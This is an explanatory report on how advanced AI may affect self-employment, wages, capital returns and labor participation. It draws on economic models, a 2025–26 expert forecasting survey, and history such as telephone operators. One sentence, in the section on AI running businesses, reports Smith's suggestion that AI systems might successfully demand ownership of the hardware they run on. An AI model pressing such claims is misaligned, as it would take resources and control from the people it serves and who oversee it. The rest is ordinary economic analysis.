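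Prices could fall further. A single company serving all 1,000 shops would pay the $500 only once, so serving each shop would cost it $10.50 a month. It could undercut every one-person business in the city, unless the difficulties of managing a large firm canceled its advantage.

Owners would keep more of their income if they had something newcomers couldn't copy. Land is the clearest example, as the 63-fold rise in rents suggests. A license is valuable only while the law keeps competitors out, and a government could let AI do the licensed work. A reputation is valuable when customers can't easily judge quality themselves. The Rajans argue in a Chicago Booth article that established companies can keep customers without the latest technology because they can already assure them of reliable service. But a newly laid-off worker has no such reputation, and AI services can build their own.

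Savings would also help, but how much someone would need depends on what limits growth. Korinek and Suh's illustrative settings imply that capital earns about 6 percent a year after wear and tear at the start, and 40 percent under full automation. At 40 percent, savings of $150,000 would provide $60,000 a year. If land or minerals limit growth, the return eventually falls to 4 percent, and the same income requires $1.5 million. Even owners of computer chips couldn't count on exceptional profits, because high returns lead others to build more chips.

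### When AI runs the business

An AI agent that could do all of a solo owner's work could also choose what to sell, set prices and find customers. The owner would then contribute only money, a legal name and accountability for mistakes. Customers and regulators may insist that a person be accountable, but this requirement would favor owners with enough money to cover a costly mistake.

People would also have no reason to own just one business each. A single investor could own all 50 bookkeeping services in the example and do no work for any of them. The city would then have 50 new businesses without employees but no new self-employed people. Counts of business registrations are already a poor guide to how many people make a living from their businesses, and they would become almost useless for this purpose.

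Smith also raises the possibility that AI systems will successfully demand to own the equipment they run on. Some of the profit would then not go to people. His optimistic case assumes that humans own AI.

### What could keep solo work valuable

Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if some tasks are always too hard for machines and automation doesn't outpace investment. But they point out that the human brain has limited computing capacity, so there may be no such tasks. Even if there are, most people may be unable to do them. In a version of their model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group can earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns. That would support some very well-paid solo experts, but not mass self-employment.

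Slow adoption could protect many more people for a time. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the Rajans note that the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. General-purpose AI could bring automation sooner than that, because one model can serve thousands of businesses that would each have needed their own system.

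*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that needs data to learn new tasks, and the last tasks always take a long time to automate. For example, if people still did 10 percent of tasks after ten years, they might still do 1 percent after a hundred. But long-run wages stagnate in this model while the economy grows explosively. Slow automation therefore gives people time to adjust but doesn't ensure that their pay keeps up with economic growth.

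Customers may also prefer a person even when AI does the work equally well. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far, and asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly and was always available. His limit on wages depends on the assumption that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, so it wouldn't apply to workers whose customers won't accept AI at any price.

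Much of the work that people specifically want a person to do would suit the self-employed, such as personal trainers, wedding singers and private tutors. Suppose people spend 5 percent of a national income of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, on such work. That would support 25 million people earning $60,000 each, about 15 percent of today's American workforce. If AI made the economy four times as large and the share rose to 10 percent, it would support 200 million people at the same pay, more than the number of Americans now working.

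The money might not be spread evenly, because millions of people can watch the same athlete. A massage therapist can treat only one client at a time, so demand for massages would support many more workers. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that nothing guarantees enough human jobs or adequate pay, and that people still keep horses for pleasure but have far fewer of them than before cars.

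Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic jobs" if society reserves them for people after machines can do them. They find that limiting automation can keep wages growing but reduces output, slightly at first and eventually by almost all of what the economy could have produced.

If capital were widely owned, people wouldn't need to give up that output to have an income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns, or taxing its owners to pay everyone a basic income. The Rajans explain that taxing only the winners would be difficult because governments would have to decide which profits came from AI and which workers had lost their jobs to it. They also worry that generous payments would make it more expensive to hire people for the remaining jobs. If the owners of AI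 gained enough political power, as Thompson and colleagues fear, they could block such a policy.

If people received a large enough dividend, many might work for themselves because they enjoyed it. A potter could open a studio, sell a few bowls a month and lose money every year. She would count as self-employed, but she would pay her rent from the dividend.

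## How well can anyone forecast the outcome?

Nobody knows whether AI will lead to self-employed craftspeople living on dividends, freelancers without customers or an economy much like today's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough attempt to put numbers on the question, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

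Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The researchers had hoped for 50 Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but got two.

### What the survey found

The survey described three levels AI might reach by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
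|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day, but few solutions to hard research problems | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and housework as fast as a person | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper, and companies run as well as by a very good chief executive | 14.0% |

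The respondents then forecast the US economy using their own views about AI, and again under each of the three scenarios. These are the economists' median forecasts, overall and with rapid progress:

| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | About 59% | 55.0% |
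| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist doesn't expect anything close to mass unemployment as officially measured. But if labor force participation fell to 55 percent and unemployment rose to 6 percent, only about 52 percent of adults would have work, compared with 59 percent now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost workers to AI, because participation in 2050 is about four points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Aging and other trends account for the rest of the fall.

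Schrager cites what appears to be this survey as evidence that unemployment and participation won't change much even if AI takes off quickly. That is fair for unemployment but not for participation. The annual participation rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62 percent in 2050, well above even the economists' main forecast.

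None of the survey's 14 questions about long-term economic outcomes concerns self-employment. The participation forecasts provide a hint, since self-employed people count as participating. If economists expected most displaced workers to start businesses, they would have little reason to forecast such a large fall in participation.

Another hint comes from a question about types of job, which counts employees on payrolls and so puts many of the self-employed in a leftover category with government and farm workers. That category shrinks from 17 percent of the labor force to about 9 percent by 2050, too small for an economy in which a fifth of workers are self-employed. But the 9 percent is what remains after subtracting the other median forecasts, not a figure that anyone forecast directly.

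### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Forecasts varied more within the groups than between them. The four groups' median forecasts for participation in 2050 after rapid progress ranged only from 54 to 58 percent, while the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 44 to 61 percent.

Individual economists were also very unsure. In that scenario, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance that participation would be below 45.5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 61 percent. The low end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, while the high end is close to today's rate.

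Tom Cunningham, an economist, had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. These are the results for participation:

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about the economy, given AI's progress | 85.2% | 56.7% |
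| Disagreement between economists about the economy, given AI's progress | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own doubt about AI's progress | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI's progress | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An example shows why the number in the last row is so small. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, and both think it would lower participation by three points. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 points. Two economists who both assume rapid progress can easily differ by ten points if one expects new jobs to appear and the other doesn't.

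The 2050 result is less convincing than the 2030 one. The scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030, so two economists could agree about that year and still imagine very different AI in 2045. The calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. The scenarios also combine software with robots, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different machines. But the first problem hardly affects the 2030 forecasts, and there too disagreement about the economy was far larger than disagreement about AI.

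Economists expected modest effects from powerful AI, citing the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of chips and power, and an aging population. Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may also have stayed too close to past trends because the survey showed historical graphs beside the questions.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

AI has improved faster than in the slow scenario, at least in work done on a computer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. The projects typically take a person over a day and aren't limited to programming, so AI is already near the slow scenario's standard for 2030 on a wider range of work. AI has also now solved several famous problems in mathematics, whereas in the slow scenario it rarely solves difficult research problems.

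The moderate scenario's five-day software jobs are a harder standard, and the rapid scenario is further off. None of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work in the fall met its standard for an employee. Robots could also improve much more slowly than software, which was the most common way respondents departed from the scenarios as written.

The economists' median forecasts for participation in 2050 were 59.2 percent with slow progress, 57 percent with moderate progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. Ruling out slow progress, and dividing its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion to their own probabilities, would lower the weighted average by only about one percentage point.

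A second panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still expected it to bring participation down to 55 percent by 2050. Computer scientists, whom the main survey didn't include as a group, expected participation to fall to 50 percent. The two panels contained different people, so the higher probability doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But in April, Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) described such a change.

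Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* reported in August 2026 on a May poll of prominent American economists. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* gives the share of responses for each answer, weighted by each economist's confidence.

| Effect of AI over ten years | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially higher unemployment in advanced countries | 9% | Almost two-thirds | 25% |
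| Lower earning potential for substantial numbers of high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Much greater uncertainty about the returns to education | 69% | Not given | Not given |

Some of them thought unemployment was the wrong thing to ask about. In comments published by the Clark Center, Erik Hurst wrote that technologies that displace labor have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment, and James Stock also thought lower participation was more likely. Richard Schmalensee wrote that there "could be a lot of underemployment", which would include freelancers with too few customers. This poll had no question about self-employment either.

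Early data differ from the main survey's forecasts. The median economist expected labor force participation to fall by 1.6 percentage points between January 2025 and the start of 2030. By November 2026 it had fallen by 0.8 points, half the expected drop in less than two years. Unemployment was 4 percent, a point below the forecast for 2030. Retirement and low immigration could explain much of the fall in participation, so participation could end up below the forecast even if AI has had little effect.

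### Earlier forecasts about machines and work

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and that people would work about 15 hours a week. He thought unemployment caused by technology would be a temporary problem of adjustment.

Keynes was right about growth, as output per person in the United States is now more than six times its 1930 level. But he also predicted a 15-hour week, which is 780 hours a year, and Americans still work about 1,800. He underestimated how much more people would want to buy, including medical care and travel that hardly anyone could have had in 1930. An American content with the average living standard of 1930 could probably earn it by working less than a day a week, but few employers offer such jobs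 and few people want to live that way.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford made the best-known modern estimate in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning experts judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then estimated the risk of automation for 702 occupations from the skills each requires. Jobs with a risk above 70 percent made up 47 percent of US employment. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within "a decade or two".

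Many people read Frey and Osborne's estimate as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, although the two said they weren't estimating how many jobs would be lost. Since they published it, US employment has risen from about 144 million to 164 million. The estimate also depended on treating each occupation as a single thing that machines either could or couldn't do. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn allowed for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do, and found that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

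Frey and Osborne were right that computers would spread well beyond routine work, but some of their rankings now look backward. They put the risk of automation below 10 percent for writers and graphic designers and at about 90 percent for roofers. They had assumed that creative work would be among the last things computers could do. Language models and image generators can now write and draw, while roofers are among the workers least exposed to AI on the index that Palagashvili used.

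Researchers still don't agree on which jobs are exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts five competing measures of exposure that give different results. Karger and colleagues found no relation between one widely used measure and the occupations that economists expected to grow.

A forecast can also seem right for the wrong reason. A 1978 BBC program, described in Chicago Booth Review, warned that microprocessors would "cost millions of jobs". British unemployment more than doubled over the next six years, but mostly because of a deep recession, and employment later passed its 1978 level. If the United States has a recession in 2027, forecasts of AI unemployment might seem to come true in the same way.

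### Telephone operators

Early telephone users asked an operator, usually a young woman, to connect each call by hand. In 1889, an inventor produced a machine that could do this. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

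People who tried to forecast how automation would affect telephone operators did badly. At congressional hearings around 1940, a speaker warned that machines would take over completely "in a few years". Instead, the number of operators reached about 342,000 by mid-century, nearly twice the 1920 number, because Americans were making many more calls. In 1964, when the number had fallen below 250,000, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over. AT&T's group of companies installed its first permanent electronic exchange the next year, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators were left, according to Price (2019), *Goodbye, Operator*.

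Both forecasters knew roughly what the machines of their day could do. The first underestimated how hard it was to reorganize a company around them. Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T's equipment, prices, billing and customer service had all developed around operators, so replacing one task meant changing many others. Automation also paid off only in larger markets until the technology improved. Baker, the second forecaster, underestimated what the next machine would be able to do.

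A new one-person business has no billing department to reorganize, so it might adopt AI faster than a large company. Small independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges well before AT&T did. But few American businesses without employees were using generative AI in 2025, so being small isn't enough to make a business adopt it quickly.

Even a correct forecast of total employment would have missed what happened to the operators. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a second study by Feigenbaum and Gross, compared cities that automated at different times. The data covered 3,000 cities, more than 300 of which switched to machines between 1920 and 1940 (Conversable Economist, 2024). Young women who entered the job market after the switch were as likely to have work as before, because office and service jobs grew. Women who had already been operators were more likely to be in lower-paying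 work, or out of work, ten years later.

### How modest doubts add up

Five things are uncertain in these cases: what machines can do, how fast employers adopt them, how much demand grows when prices fall, what new work appears, and how institutions such as benefits and labor law respond. Their response affects whether people who lose their jobs become unemployed. In the Clark Center's poll, Iván Werning wrote that unemployment is more likely where unemployment benefits are high, and José Scheinkman expected it to rise more in countries with rigid wages.

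Suppose a forecaster's best guess for each of the five is 50 percent, but 30 or 70 percent would be just as believable. These numbers are invented.

| Source of uncertainty | What the forecaster must guess | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of today's work that AI can do | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Adoption | Share of that work that employers give to AI | 30% | 50% | 70% |
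| Demand | Share of the lost work that higher sales don't bring back | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| New tasks | Share of the remaining loss that new work doesn't replace | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Institutions | Share of displaced people who look for jobs instead of working for themselves | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **All five multiplied** | **Rise in unemployment, as a share of the labor force** | **0.2%** | **3.1%** | **16.8%** |

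Applied to today's labor force, the low case is about 400,000 people and the high case is nearly 29 million. The high case is about 70 times the low case, even though each guess is within 20 percentage points of the middle.

The five guesses are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If each value is equally likely and the five are unrelated, unemployment rises by between 0.9 and 6.1 percentage points in 83 percent of the 243 possible combinations. That is still a wide range, from 1.6 million to 10.5 million people. The increase in self-employment has the same range, because in this example the displaced people who don't look for jobs work for themselves. The forecaster therefore can't say which of the two will grow more.

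The five may well be related. A very capable AI might be easier to adopt and might also do most of the new tasks, which would make extreme results more common. If all five always moved together, the 16.8 percent case would occur one time in three instead of one in 243. Governments could make extreme results less common by restricting AI when job losses mount.

Learning exactly what AI will be able to do would improve the forecast only a little. If the forecaster knew that the first number was 50 percent, the same range of 0.9 to 6.1 points would cover 88 percent of the combinations instead of 83. The other four uncertainties, which are mostly about people and companies, would remain.

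AI may help with some forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the advance plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results. Across 3,068 results from 39 papers, their forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no effect. A government could use such forecasts when deciding whether to try French-style insurance for unemployed people who start businesses. Predicting how many Americans will be self-employed in 2040 is much harder, because no earlier economy had AI this capable.
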